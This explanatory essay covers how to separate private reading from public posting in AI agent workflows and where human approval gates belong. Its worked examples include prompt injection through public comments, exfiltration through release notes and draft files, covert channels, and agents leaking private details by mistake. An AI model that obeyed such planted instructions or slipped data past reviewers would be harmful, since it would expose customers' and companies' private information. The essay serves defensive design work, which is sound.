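# Separating private reading from public writing in AI agent workflows, and where human approval belongs

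## The problem: one workflow that reads in private and writes in public

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools, such as a search function or a mail client, in a loop until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, answer email, write code and publish updates. In many of these jobs, the agent reads private material and then posts something that anyone can see. If a single run does both, private material can end up in the post. The usual remedy is to have one step read and another publish, and to hold the draft between them until a person has reviewed it. Where to divide the work and what the person should check depend on which kind of leak the designer wants to stop.

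### Agents, tools and sessions

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), whose posts on agent security are the basis for much of the later work, also uses the loop of tool calls as his working definition of an agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents within bounds, divides an agent into four parts: a language model, a system prompt that sets its role, a set of tools with descriptions in ordinary language, and the scaffolding, which is conventional program code that connects the other parts. The model only produces text. When that text is a request for a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model can see. A session is one run with one context. A new session starts with an empty context and has nothing from the previous one unless a file or a message carries it over.

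Some tools fetch information and others act on the world. *Agent-Sentry* divides the tools that fetch into trusted and untrusted. In a mail client, for example, tools that read the contact list or drafts folder are trusted because the client itself manages that data, while tools that read incoming messages and attachments are untrusted because these may come from strangers. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written. Most of it is harmless, and it need not look suspicious.

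A hypothetical software company wants an agent to write its release notes, the public page listing what changed in each new version. The company keeps a private bug tracker, where tickets include customers' names, excerpts from their error logs and descriptions of security holes that some users haven't patched. It also has a public issue page where anyone can comment. For each release, the agent searches the tracker for closed tickets, reads the public comments to see which bugs people cared about, writes the notes and posts them. Searching the tracker is a private-reading step, one that can read material not meant for the audience of the final output. Posting is a public-writing step, one that can put text or data where people outside the company can see it. The posting tool holds a publishing credential, the key required to publish to the site. In the simplest setup, the agent does all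 of this in one session, and nobody reads the notes before it posts them.

### Two ways for the notes to leak

Suppose an outsider posts a comment on the public issue page that looks like a bug report but also tells any agent that reads it to look up certain other tickets and include their details in the notes. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content for an agent to read and follow. If the agent complies, it searches the tracker with its own legitimate access and publishes what it finds on the website, where the outsider can read it. Security researchers call this exfiltration, the transfer of private data to a place where an outsider can read it.

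Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but this also lets a stranger direct them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models cannot reliably rank instructions by origin, because the company's request and the stranger's comment reach them as one sequence of tokens. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone talks a model into breaking its own rules and the usual damage is embarrassment for the vendor. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls an agent under prompt injection "honest but vulnerable" because it has no aim of its own against the user but mistakes planted text for part of its task.

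The other leak can happen without an attacker or planted text. For example, a ticket records that an import function crashed on a malformed patient file from a particular hospital, and the agent names the hospital to make its note concrete and helpful. The agent might also describe a repaired security hole in enough detail that readers learn how to attack everyone still running the old version. In both cases, the company had authorised every tool call.

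Most of that ticket is acceptable where it started, since the hospital told the support team about the crash to get it fixed. The problem arose when the information moved to a different audience, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps describe. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) summarizes the theory as saying that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A customer's name may pass from the hospital to a support engineer for a repair, but putting it on a public page changes the recipient and breaks the terms.

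Agents are uneven at judging what to withhold. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a benchmark built on contextual integrity, includes a case in which a personnel officer asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, a current OpenAI model, to send an update about a job candidate using material in Gmail and Google Docs. The agent discloses more than the setting allows. Across the benchmark's tests, agents were much better at withholding obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, than contextual details, such as a person's preferences. This is a problem for release notes, where a damaging detail is more likely to be half a sentence about who reported a bug than anything resembling a card number. *Loyal Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time. That figure is too old to serve as an estimate for present models, but the Astra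 case suggests that the problem persists.

Willison (2026) treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems and worries more about injection. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) applies the same control to both. It treats the agent as untrusted whether harm comes from an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of a task, because even a cooperative agent can carry a sensitive value from one tool into another, and a limit at the tool boundary works the same way in each case. Both positions seem right about different things. The damage to the hospital is the same either way, but a detector for planted instructions will never catch a mistake that involved none. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes a similar technical distinction between confusion about whose instructions the agent is following and data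 flowing into a call where it does not belong. Its example of the second is an agent that debugs an application, emails a report to a teammate as asked, and sends sensitive data along with it.

### Removing one part of three

In June 2025 Willison named the combination that makes this theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is vulnerable to theft by anyone who can get text in front of it. The original release-notes agent has all three. So did GitHub's own connector for agents, and researchers had demonstrated such a theft against it a few weeks earlier.

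Removing any one part prevents the theft because the attacker's instruction has to get in, it has to reach something worth stealing, and the stolen material has to get out. If the release-notes agent never reads public comments, the outsider can't use them to give it instructions. If it reads comments but cannot open the tracker, the outsider may steer it but will find only what was already public. If it reads both but cannot post or send anything, ticket details may end up in a draft, but the draft stays inside the company. None of these protections relies on the model recognising an attack.

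Willison finds that last property missing from commercial "guardrail" products, which try to detect malicious text. A vendor may advertise that its filter catches 95% of attacks, but he counts that as failure by web security standards, since an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through. In practice, Willison considers the route for sending data out the easiest part to restrict without making the system much less useful. He welcomed Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released for ChatGPT in June 2026, because it limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Even with Lockdown Mode on, planted text can still enter the conversation and distort an answer.

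This advice is hard to apply to the release-notes agent because its job is to publish. The company can block every other way for data to leave (web requests, images that load from outside addresses, links for someone to click), but the agent will still have a posting tool, so the company can only control what reaches that tool. Not every restriction that prevents theft also prevents mistakes. An agent that reads private tickets and posts to the web can still name the hospital by mistake, even if it never reads anything written by an outsider.

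The newest models are much harder to hijack, but there is still reason to make the cuts. Willison (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026, in which all 720 injection attempts against three of Anthropic's latest models failed. The models were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an automated permission check switched on. In a public contest, about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant built on the older Claude Opus 4.6. Willison accepts that the training is working but still advises against any deployment in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker may succeed where thousands failed. Publishing a page is close to irreversible once others have copied it. A month after the Anthropic result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack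 on Claude Code that he said worked 80% of the time. The attack ran hostile code without the model following any planted instruction, so it does not contradict the 720 failures, but it shows that they support only a narrow claim.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a design guideline published on 31 October 2025, turns the three-part combination into a rule for developers. An agent has property A if it can process untrustworthy inputs, B if it can access sensitive systems or private data, and C if it can change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

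Meta explains the permitted pairs with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message carries instructions to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Any of the pairs breaks that attack, at a different price, and the same choice is open to the release-notes agent:

| Pair the agent keeps | Email-Bot, in Meta's example | The release-notes agent |
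|---|---|---|
| A and B: untrusted input, private data | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Reads comments and tickets, and leaves a draft for a person to check |
| B and C: private data, outside effects | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Reads tickets that staff wrote, ignores outsiders' text, and posts |
| A and C: untrusted input, outside effects | Has no access to sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | Reads public comments and public code changes, never the tracker, and posts |

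If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta does not allow the agent to run on its own and requires at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable means of validation. The alternative is to start a new session with a fresh context, which is the basis of most attempts to publish in stages.

An agent may also change pairs partway through a session, provided that the change never completes the chain from untrusted input through private data to the outside. Meta's example is a one-way switch in which the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then loses its ability to communicate externally when it begins using internal systems. The order matters because what the agent has read stays in its context. A release-notes agent could read comments and look up documentation online, give up its network access, and only then open the tracker. If the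 scaffolding later restored the posting tool in the same session, the agent would have the outsider's comment, the private tickets and a way to send data out.

The properties are harder to tell apart in real data than in the table. A commentary on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), points out that spam and private correspondence sit in one inbox, so a tool that can read one can read the other. The release-notes company has the same problem, since its private tickets contain passages that support staff pasted from customers' emails. For an internal coding agent, Meta proposes filtering sources by their authors' lineage, with people reviewing false alarms. Such a filter would pass a ticket that an employee opened but an outsider in effect wrote, unless it tracked the authorship of each passage. The commentary also guesses that "change state" does not include an agent's own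 stored notes, and adds that this would matter for agents with a lasting scratch pad. It matters for any workflow that spans several sessions, because a fresh context is no longer clean once it loads a file that an earlier, hijacked session wrote.

Meta says the rule is not enough to prevent spam, hallucinations, excessive privileges or an agent's mistakes, or milder results of injection such as false statements in an answer. A design can also satisfy the rule and still fail because a user clicks through a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege (giving a program only the access its job requires), and acknowledges that it will fit some background processes badly because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective there. For publishing, the exclusion of mistakes is the important one, since the design in the middle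 row of the table fully satisfies the rule but does not protect the hospital.

Within two days, Willison (2025) raised a more basic objection in *New prompt injection papers*. He praised the rule, partly because property C covers harms that his own trifecta had ignored, such as altered or deleted data. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the overlap of untrusted input and the power to change things "safe", when that pair can do harm without any private data. Making an exception for it, he added, would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without B can write and communicate freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk".

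The reply defends the rule by defining B very broadly. A release-notes agent that reads public comments and holds the publishing credential, but has no access to the tracker, cannot leak a ticket. However, an outsider could get it to post a false security warning or a link to a malicious download under the company's name. If the official website counts as a sensitive system, as it presumably should on Ayzenberg's reading, this agent has all three properties and needs supervision. A developer who works only from the short labels would probably miss that.

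Willison nonetheless judged the rule the best practical advice available, because of a paper published the same month, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The paper tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt over many attempts. For most of the defences, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose above 90%. Defences that had reported rates near zero had mostly been tested against fixed lists of attacks.

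### Untrusted reader from privileged actor, private reader from public writer

Two different ways of dividing an agent go by similar names, and a workflow can have one without the other.

The reader/actor split keeps untrusted text away from the model that can call tools. Its best-known form is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. A privileged model calls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools processes the untrusted data. If the privileged model needs, say, an email address from a stranger's message, the quarantined model finds it and the system stores it in a variable. The privileged model can then pass the variable to a tool by name without seeing its contents. In the release-notes workflow, a quarantined model would read the public comments, so no comment could start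 a search of the tracker.

The private/public split prevents a model that has read private material from publishing directly. One session searches the tracker and writes a draft but has no publishing credential. Once the draft is approved, a separate session or a plain program with no access to the tracker posts it.

The reader/actor split does not prevent every leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a dual LLM agent answers email. A planted instruction cannot add a tool call and can only make the quarantined model's answer wrong. But the quarantined model also has access to the user's private notes, and under injection it quotes them in its answer. The privileged side then sends the reply as planned. Leaks can also happen without an attacker, because a privileged model that reads tickets and posts notes in one context can make the hospital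 mistake however well the comments are quarantined.

The private/public split has the opposite gap. If the drafting session reads public comments alongside the tickets, a planted instruction can still fill the draft with private details, and a publishing step that posts whatever it receives will post those too. The split creates a point where someone can inspect the text before publication, but it does little good if nobody does. A workflow may therefore need both splits. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) argues that an injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or let untrusted content trigger a capability that the agent's permissions did not include. The private/public split guards against the first, and the reader/actor split guards against the second.

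### Where the draft waits and what a person approves

A staging channel is a private place where proposed output waits between the drafting session and the publishing step. It may be a drafts folder, a buffered file, an internal chat channel or a pull request (a proposed change that awaits review) in a private code repository. The release-notes company might use a folder that its staff can read but its website can't access. An approval gate is the point where the workflow stops until a person, or a program standing in for one, lets it continue. A classifier or second model that makes this decision is called an automated reviewer.

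Designers can ask a person to approve each action, the plan, or the finished output. Under per-action approval, the workflow asks before each tool call. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that seeks confirmation for any action such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. Under plan approval, the person reviews the intended steps before any of them run, such as searching the closed tickets for this version, reading the comments, writing a draft, and posting it. Under output approval, the person reviews the finished text before it is published, as when someone checks Email-Bot's draft.

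For the release-notes agent, these approval points catch different problems. A reviewer can't see the hospital mistake in the plan, which is the same for every release, or in the list of ticket searches, which looks normal. The hospital's name appears in the finished text, or in the call to the posting tool if the approval screen shows the full contents. A planted instruction may be detectable earlier, because it may lead the agent to search for tickets unrelated to the release, but only a reviewer who is still reading each request would notice. Even when approving the final output, a reviewer who has never opened the ticket may assume the hospital was happy to share its name.

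Labels can supply part of what the reviewer lacks. A label is a mark on data that records who may read it (its confidentiality) or how far to trust its source (its integrity). A workflow that carried labels through to the draft could flag the sentence that came from a restricted ticket. It could not block every such sentence, because the fact that a bug existed also came from the private tracker, and the page exists to tell users about it. Release notes always involve some declassification, a deliberate decision to let private data, or something derived from it, become public. In the one-session version of the agent, private information becomes public as a by-product of writing the text, without anyone making that decision.

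## Theory: what a split can and cannot guarantee

In the early 1970s, designers of military computers faced a version of the release-notes problem. One machine held files at several levels of secrecy, people with different clearances shared it, and nobody could check every program that ran on it. The designers wanted rules that would keep secrets in even when a program was faulty or hostile. Those rules don't depend on how a program works inside, so they apply to a language model as well as to a compiler. They also show fairly definitely that splitting an agent into a session that reads and a session that publishes does not keep secrets by itself. The split helps if the link between the sessions is very narrow, or if someone decides what may cross it.

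### No write down

Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), a MITRE Corporation report, described a computer system mathematically and precisely defined "security" and "compromise". Under the model's reading rule, people and programs may read only what their clearance covers. When Bell and LaPadula later refined the model to separate reading from writing, they found it also needed a rule for writing, now usually called "no write down". A program that can read secret files may not write to less secret ones. Otherwise it could copy a secret file into a public one, and anybody could read the copy without breaking the reading rule.

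The computer scientist Dorothy Denning put both rules into a compact form in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Write A → B if information of class A may flow into class B. A process p, with its own class, then faces two conditions:

- p may read an object a only if class(a) → class(p)
- p may write to an object b only if class(p) → class(b)

Anything that travels from a to b through p has to satisfy both, so class(a) → class(b) holds without anyone examining what p wrote or predicting what it will do with what it read. For the release-notes agent, the rule means a session that can open the private tracker may not post to the public page, whatever the post contains.

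The conditions apply only to the current labels, so a system that relabelled every file as public and then allowed every access would satisfy them. Any guarantee therefore also depends on how labels change as data moves.

### Labels that combine

Denning's model has five parts: storage objects, processes, security classes, the flow relation →, and an operator ⊕ that combines classes. If a program computes a result from a and b, the result belongs to class(a) ⊕ class(b). In her example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and a result that draws on medical and financial data may go only to places cleared for both.

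Denning showed that, under weak assumptions, the classes form a lattice. In a lattice, any two classes have a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both, and ⊕ returns that bound. One of the assumptions is that flow is transitive, so if A → B and B → C, then A → C. She justified this by consistency. If a program copies a into b, such as a staging folder, and then copies b into c, it has copied a into c, so a policy that allows both steps but forbids the direct copy is inconsistent.

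Information can also move without anyone copying it. In the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", a reader who knows that b started nonzero can learn whether a was zero by checking b afterwards, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow. If the release-notes agent adds a line about security exactly when a ticket describes a security hole, readers can infer from a missing line that no ticket did.

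Integrity labels work in the opposite direction from confidentiality labels. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, credits Biba with the rule that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require trustworthy input. Combined data therefore takes the most restrictive confidentiality and the lowest integrity of its inputs. With two values for each, there are four possible labels, from public and trusted, which anyone may use for anything, to private and untrusted, which is the most restricted.

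### The release-notes agent, label by label

For an agent, the object that matters is the context. In FIDES, one of the systems that enforce labels in software, the planning model's context has a label that combines the labels of everything the model has seen, as *SPA* describes it, and the system checks each tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments. The release-notes agent in its one-session form would go through these stages:

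| Step | Label of the context afterwards | May the session post to the public page? |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the company's instructions | Public, trusted | Yes |
| Reads the public comments | Public, untrusted | Yes for secrecy; no if the page accepts only trusted text |
| Searches the private tracker | Private, untrusted | No |
| Writes the draft | Private, untrusted, and so is the draft | No |

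The last row applies to every word of the draft, including the version number, which the agent copied from the company's own instructions, because there is no reliable way to tell from outside the model which inputs affected which words. In an ordinary program, a tool can trace each value to work out which inputs affected which outputs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the equivalent for language models an open challenge, since a designer can currently assume only that the output carries all the labels of all the inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) considers labels that record how much information an output carries about each input, but adds that someone would still have to decide which parts of a context to label separately when its tokens may mix several sources.

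*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives an example of the rule. An agent reads a page from an outside site, and the running label records that the site has influenced the session. When the agent later tries to write to a destination that requires the user's own integrity level, the write fails with a runtime error. The agent can still make other calls that the new label permits.

If labels can only rise, they soon block useful work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents the dual LLM pattern as a remedy, because the planning model never sees the untrusted text and its label stays usable for longer. In the release-notes workflow, this would help with the integrity part of the label but not the confidentiality part, since whichever model writes about the closed tickets has to read them.

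### What it would mean for nothing to leak

According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility*, Bell and LaPadula's model describes access controls that prevent illegal flows but doesn't define what the absence of an illegal flow means. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) introduced noninterference to supply that definition. According to SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one domain is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later sees.

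Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give a version for programs that compares two runs. Let M₁ and M₂ be two states of the system's memory, and write ≈ for "an observer with access only to public data cannot tell these apart". A program c satisfies noninterference if, for all M₁ and M₂:

M₁ ≈ M₂ implies c(M₁) ≈ c(M₂)

The full definition requires this at every level of secrecy. Two copies of the release-notes company might be identical except for which hospital the crashed patient file in the private ticket came from. If the public pages can differ as a result, the workflow has leaked something about the hospital. A model's wording varies from run to run, so a fair comparison would cover the whole range of pages each copy might produce.

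This test is demanding, but the version in Myers and colleagues ignores how long a program takes and whether it finishes, so an agent that published later whenever a ticket was serious could still pass. Useful release notes, however, cannot pass, because users could not learn what the company had fixed from a page that stayed the same whatever the tracker contained.

### Two sessions joined by free text

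Now suppose the company adopts the private/public split. A drafting session saves its text in a private folder, and a separate publishing session reads the draft and posts it.

By the rules above, the draft is private because a private session wrote it. The publishing session starts out public, but it becomes private when it opens the draft, and then it may not post. If the company enforces labels across the two sessions, nothing gets published. If it doesn't, and treats the new session as clean because its context started empty, the label is lost while the hospital's name is still in the text. The two-copies test gives the same result as before, because changing the hospital in the ticket can change the published page.

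Denning described this failure in 1976. She took a short program that copies a secret value into a public variable by means of implicit flows, and split it into two processes that run one after the other with a shared variable between them. The secret, a, is either true or false:

1. The first process sets c to false. If a is false, it then sets c to true.
2. The second process sets b to false. If c is false, it then sets b to true.

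At the end, b always equals a. When a is true, the first process never writes to c after c is initially set, so a system that raises a variable's label only when something writes to it leaves c public. The second process starts with a fresh label, reads the public c, and writes a public b. Neither process's label ever falls, but the system discards the first process's label when that process ends. In one repair that Denning described, when the first process ends, the system raises the label on every object that process could have changed, whether or not it did.

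Private information can also leak without a draft. Suppose the drafting session leaves a "hold" file whenever a ticket describes an unpatched vulnerability, and the publishing session posts a routine notice whenever it finds no such file. An outsider who knows this arrangement can tell whether there is such a ticket by checking for the notice. A design that labels only existing files would miss this leak, because the absence of a file also conveys private information.

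The split still limits what an attacker can do next. If planted text survives in the draft and takes over the publishing session, the attacker can steal only what the drafting session already put in the folder, because the publishing session can't search the tracker. But the folder may contain a great deal, because free text can hold a lot of information.

### How much fits through the link

A field that can take n values carries at most log₂ n bits. If the drafting session can only choose one of 8 categories for a fixed bug, such as "crash on import" or "login failure", its choice carries at most 3 bits. An ordinary program can then turn the category into a sentence that staff wrote in advance. No hospital's name can get through, because no category contains one.

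A standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so each can carry up to log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits. A 280-character free-text field can therefore carry up to about 1,840 bits, enough for seven 256-bit encryption keys. Ordinary prose carries far less, but an attacker who controls the drafting session doesn't have to write ordinary prose, and a secret as short as a customer's name would probably be enough for them.

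Small choices can add up to a large leak. If a release assigns each of 40 tickets to one of 8 categories, the list can carry 120 bits. An attacker who gets only 3 bits per release needs 86 releases to extract a 256-bit key. Sorting the 40 lines by category before publication removes any information encoded in their order, leaving only the number of tickets in each category. There are about 63 million ways to divide 40 tickets among 8 categories, so these counts can still carry roughly 26 bits. A program that the drafting session cannot influence has to do the sorting.

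The number of bits released measures the quantity of information but is a poor guide to the harm it could do. One bit can reveal whether the current version has an unpatched security hole, and three bits can identify which of eight hospitals lost a file. Staff should therefore choose menu categories that would be safe to publish in any combination.

Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) describes an earlier design that also relied on a narrow link. A device sits between a host computer and a network and encrypts everything the host sends. Its host-side component has to pass some information, essentially packet headers, to the network side in clear text, and could in principle send user data the same way. Rushby considered that component's software too large and complex to verify, so the design puts a small "censor" on the path to check that whatever passes has the form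 of a legitimate protocol exchange. He thought this could reduce the room for illicit communication to an acceptable level. A program that accepts only known categories from a drafting session does the same job.

*GIF* (2026) instead tries to measure the flow of information inside the model by estimating how strongly each token in the context affected each token of the output. It passes these estimates, along with other evidence, to a language model that decides whether to allow the action, rather than blocking anything above a threshold. Protection based on the estimates depends on their being right, whereas the limit on how many bits a menu can carry holds whatever the model does.

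### Deciding to release

Most release notes need more than a menu, so someone has to allow some private information to cross the link. Myers and colleagues point out that real systems release private information all the time. Even a login screen that rejects a wrong password reveals that the password is not the one the user typed. A program can mark such a release with an explicit declassification, which lowers the data's label without changing the data.

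That operation is an obvious target. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced the requirement that attackers must not be able to affect what a system releases or whether it releases anything. In the later formulation by Myers and colleagues, c is a trusted program with a gap that the attacker can fill. For the release-notes workflow, the gap is the public comment. Let a be one way of filling it and a′ another. The workflow is robust if, for every such pair and all M₁ and M₂:

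c[a](M₁) ≈ c[a](M₂) implies c[a′](M₁) ≈ c[a′](M₂)

Less formally, a workflow is robust if, whenever one comment leaves an outsider unable to distinguish two versions of the company's secrets, no other comment reveals the difference. For example, suppose two trackers differ only in a ticket unrelated to the release. With an ordinary comment, the agent never opens that ticket, and the published pages match. If the comment contains a planted instruction, the agent may copy the ticket into the notes and make the pages differ, so the workflow is not robust.

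The definition does not rule out the hospital mistake. If the agent names the hospital even when the gap holds an ordinary comment, the outsider can already distinguish the two trackers, so the condition is satisfied. Myers and colleagues present robustness as one part of an answer. It reduces the problem to checking whether the releases are as intended when the attacker does nothing. Someone still has to do that checking, which for release notes includes noticing that they name the hospital.

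A reviewer cannot establish robustness by reading one draft. According to lecture notes from the University of Oregon, checking correctness involves one run, while noninterference requires comparing two runs and robust declassification four. A reviewer sees only one run. She can judge whether the draft is fit to publish, but she cannot tell what the agent would have written if a stranger had left a different comment, because that depends on the design of the workflow.

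#### What the person authorises

A release is not necessarily legitimate just because the reviewer had permission to approve release notes and approved these. Zdancewic considered the equivalent check for programs, checking whether the code has enough authority to declassify, and concluded that it is not robust when untrusted information can influence the release.

The rule that Myers and colleagues prove sufficient requires the point in the program where the release happens to have high integrity, so that an attacker cannot affect whether control gets there, and requires the data to be released to have high integrity too. Zdancewic's earlier rule had only the requirement about control. Myers and colleagues show why that was insufficient with a program in which the attacker's input selects one of two secrets and a trusted statement then releases the selected one. In the release-notes example,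 an employee approves the notes every Friday, on a schedule that no outsider can change, but a comment has determined which ticket's details are in them.

Their password example shows the same kind of laundering. A password checker has a legitimate reason to reveal whether two values match, but an attacker who can feed it another secret in place of the stored password can test guesses about that secret. Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* addresses the same problem. It defines a security guarantee for programs that release information on purpose, so that they cannot use the permitted release to launder other secrets.

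Strict robustness would prevent the release-notes agent from doing part of its job, because the company wants public comments to influence which fixes the agent highlights. Myers and colleagues allow for this with endorsement, an explicit statement that the program may treat an untrusted value as trusted. In their example, a service sells information, and the seller doesn't mind which item buyers choose to receive as long as they pay. Endorsement relaxes the condition to qualified robustness, under which the analysis treats the endorsed value as if it could be anything.

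The company can endorse a choice among tickets that staff have already cleared for publication, since any of them would be acceptable. It can't endorse a free-text draft on the same grounds, because some texts would not be acceptable. When a person approves such a draft, her review has to provide the protection that the theory would otherwise require from a trusted data source. She is both vouching for content that a stranger may have shaped and permitting its release.

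### Where the gate belongs

An approval that covers the whole release has to come after the session's last private read and before its first public write. If the reviewer approves before the last private read, the session then opens another ticket, and anything it writes afterwards may depend on that ticket, which she couldn't have considered. If she approves after the first public write, the content of that write is already public.

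Human approval has to apply to the exact text that will be posted. If a model adjusts the approved text for tone, the result is new, unreviewed output from a context that holds private material. If the model reads more comments between approval and posting, a stranger could influence what it posts. It is safest to have an ordinary program post the stored text unchanged.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed runtime for agents, makes this a single-use permission. The runtime binds the release to the agent that asked, the destination, the exact payload, the versions of the source data, the policy in force and the current register of trusted recipients. Each check prevents one way of reusing an old approval for something new. For example, if support staff reopen a ticket after the reviewer has seen the draft, the source version no longer matches. The paper does not claim noninterference, and the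 runtime cannot control what the recipient does after delivery.

"Public write" covers more than the posting tool. If the drafting session searches the web for an error message it found in a ticket, the query carries private text out of the company. An approval gate at the posting tool comes too late to prevent this leak. Once the drafting session has opened the tracker, it should therefore either have no outside access or need approval for each query.

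Plan approval cannot replace this gate because it happens before the agent reads the data. It can still contribute to integrity. If staff fix the list of tickets before any stranger's text enters the session, and the workflow enforces that list, a comment cannot send the agent to other tickets. Per-action approval meets the condition only if the posting tool sends exactly the text shown on the approval screen.

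The argument from labels also applies when a program decides what may be released. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) labels an agent's working memory highly confidential once the agent reads any sensitive record, and labels every outside destination low. A separate model call then receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "safe" if the two are unrelated. This approximates a formal check that passes only text that does not derive from a protected record. That criterion would also reject any honest release note, since the whole page derives from private tickets. Agent libOS gives models a smaller role, in which they may veto a release or refer it to someone else, but their approval is never sufficient to let it through. That seems better for publishing, because a wrong approval may put the hospital's name on the website, which is worse than the delay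 from a wrong objection.

### Meta's one-way switch

The labels support the one-way switch that Meta's Rule of Two permits, in which an agent gives up outside access before it reads private data. Until the release-notes agent opens the tracker, its context is public, so its queries reveal nothing secret. Afterwards its context is private, but it can no longer send anything out.

Reversing the order would produce the same final label, because ⊕ does not depend on order, but the first web query could then contain private text.

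Denning noticed that changing a label can reveal information. If a file's class rises only because of some secret, a user who can no longer see the file can infer the secret. Meta's switch avoids this if the agent disconnects before its first private read, because the decision to disconnect can then depend only on public information. If the agent stayed online, opened a ticket and disconnected only if the ticket was sensitive, an outsider watching its traffic could infer that the ticket was sensitive.

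The switch therefore protects secrecy as long as outside access stays off for the rest of the session and nothing the session saves reaches a later session without its label. If the agent wrote an unlabeled notes file after opening the tracker and reloaded it the following week while online, that would recreate Denning's two processes.

After the switch, the agent can finish a draft but cannot post it, so the company still needs a gate before the text can go out. The draft also has the most restrictive label, private and untrusted, because the strangers' comments have been in the context since the beginning. Meta's ordering keeps the draft inside the company until someone reviews it, but the reviewer alone must spot anything that a planted instruction put there.

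### The officer at the guard

Military systems had a gate in this position by the early 1980s. Rushby describes the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system passed freely. For messages going the other way, the guard showed each one to a human "Security Watch Officer", who decided whether to declassify it and let it through. The officer saw the message itself, after its author had finished with the secret system and before anyone on the other side could read it.

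The software around the officer caused the difficulties. The guard ran on an operating system kernel that enforced "no write down" everywhere, so every downward message needed a "trusted process", a program with permission to break the rule. Rushby quotes a report that verifying these programs took far more resources than planned. He also cites the complaint that Bell and LaPadula's model eventually included trusted processes but no way to establish when a process deserves trust. He thought the mistake was imposing one policy on the whole machine and then making exceptions to it. He preferred to isolate each function in its own component, connected by a few known lines of communication, so that only the components doing security work needed verification.

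Rushby's arrangement suits a split agent well. The drafting session can be as complicated and unreliable as language models are, provided that its only outgoing connection leads to the gate. On the far side, a small release program holds the publishing credential and accepts only text that the reviewer has approved. That program also needs protection. Heckman, Schell and Reed complained in *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* (2012) that most guards for transferring data between classified networks ran on systems that an attacker could subvert. An agent could likewise bypass the reviewer if it could edit the release program or the record of what the reviewer has approved.

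## Published designs: how staged writing and approval are built

GitHub runs agents much as Rushby recommended. The agent can read a project but cannot change it, and separate jobs carry out the changes it requests. GitHub describes the checks between request and change at length, but leaves each workflow's author to decide whether a person reads anything before it goes out. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published more specific guidance on building in a pause for human review.

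### Two jobs joined by a file

Open-source projects were dividing jobs this way before they had agents. Strangers propose changes by opening pull requests, and GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, can build and test each one. GitHub calls it a "pwn request" when a job that holds write permission and the project's secrets downloads a stranger's pull request and runs its code. If that code is hostile, it can copy the secrets or alter the project.

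GitHub's security researchers advised projects to use two jobs instead. The first has no secrets or write permission. It runs the stranger's code and saves the results and the pull request number in a file. When it finishes, a follow-up job with write permission reads the file and posts the results as a comment, without running any of the stranger's code. Hostile code could have written the file, so the follow-up job has to treat its contents as untrusted text. *Security Best Practices*, a guide from the company's research group, GitHub Next, describes automatic checks that stop a follow-up job if the job that triggered it belongs to a different repository or to a fork (somebody else's copy of the project).

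### An agent that can only make requests

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs an agent in place of the stranger's code, and GitHub assumes that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. A developer writes instructions in ordinary language below a block of settings, and a compiler turns the file into a series of GitHub Actions jobs. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the compiler fixes in advance which components run at each stage, what they may read or write, what data the stage produces and which later stages may use it.

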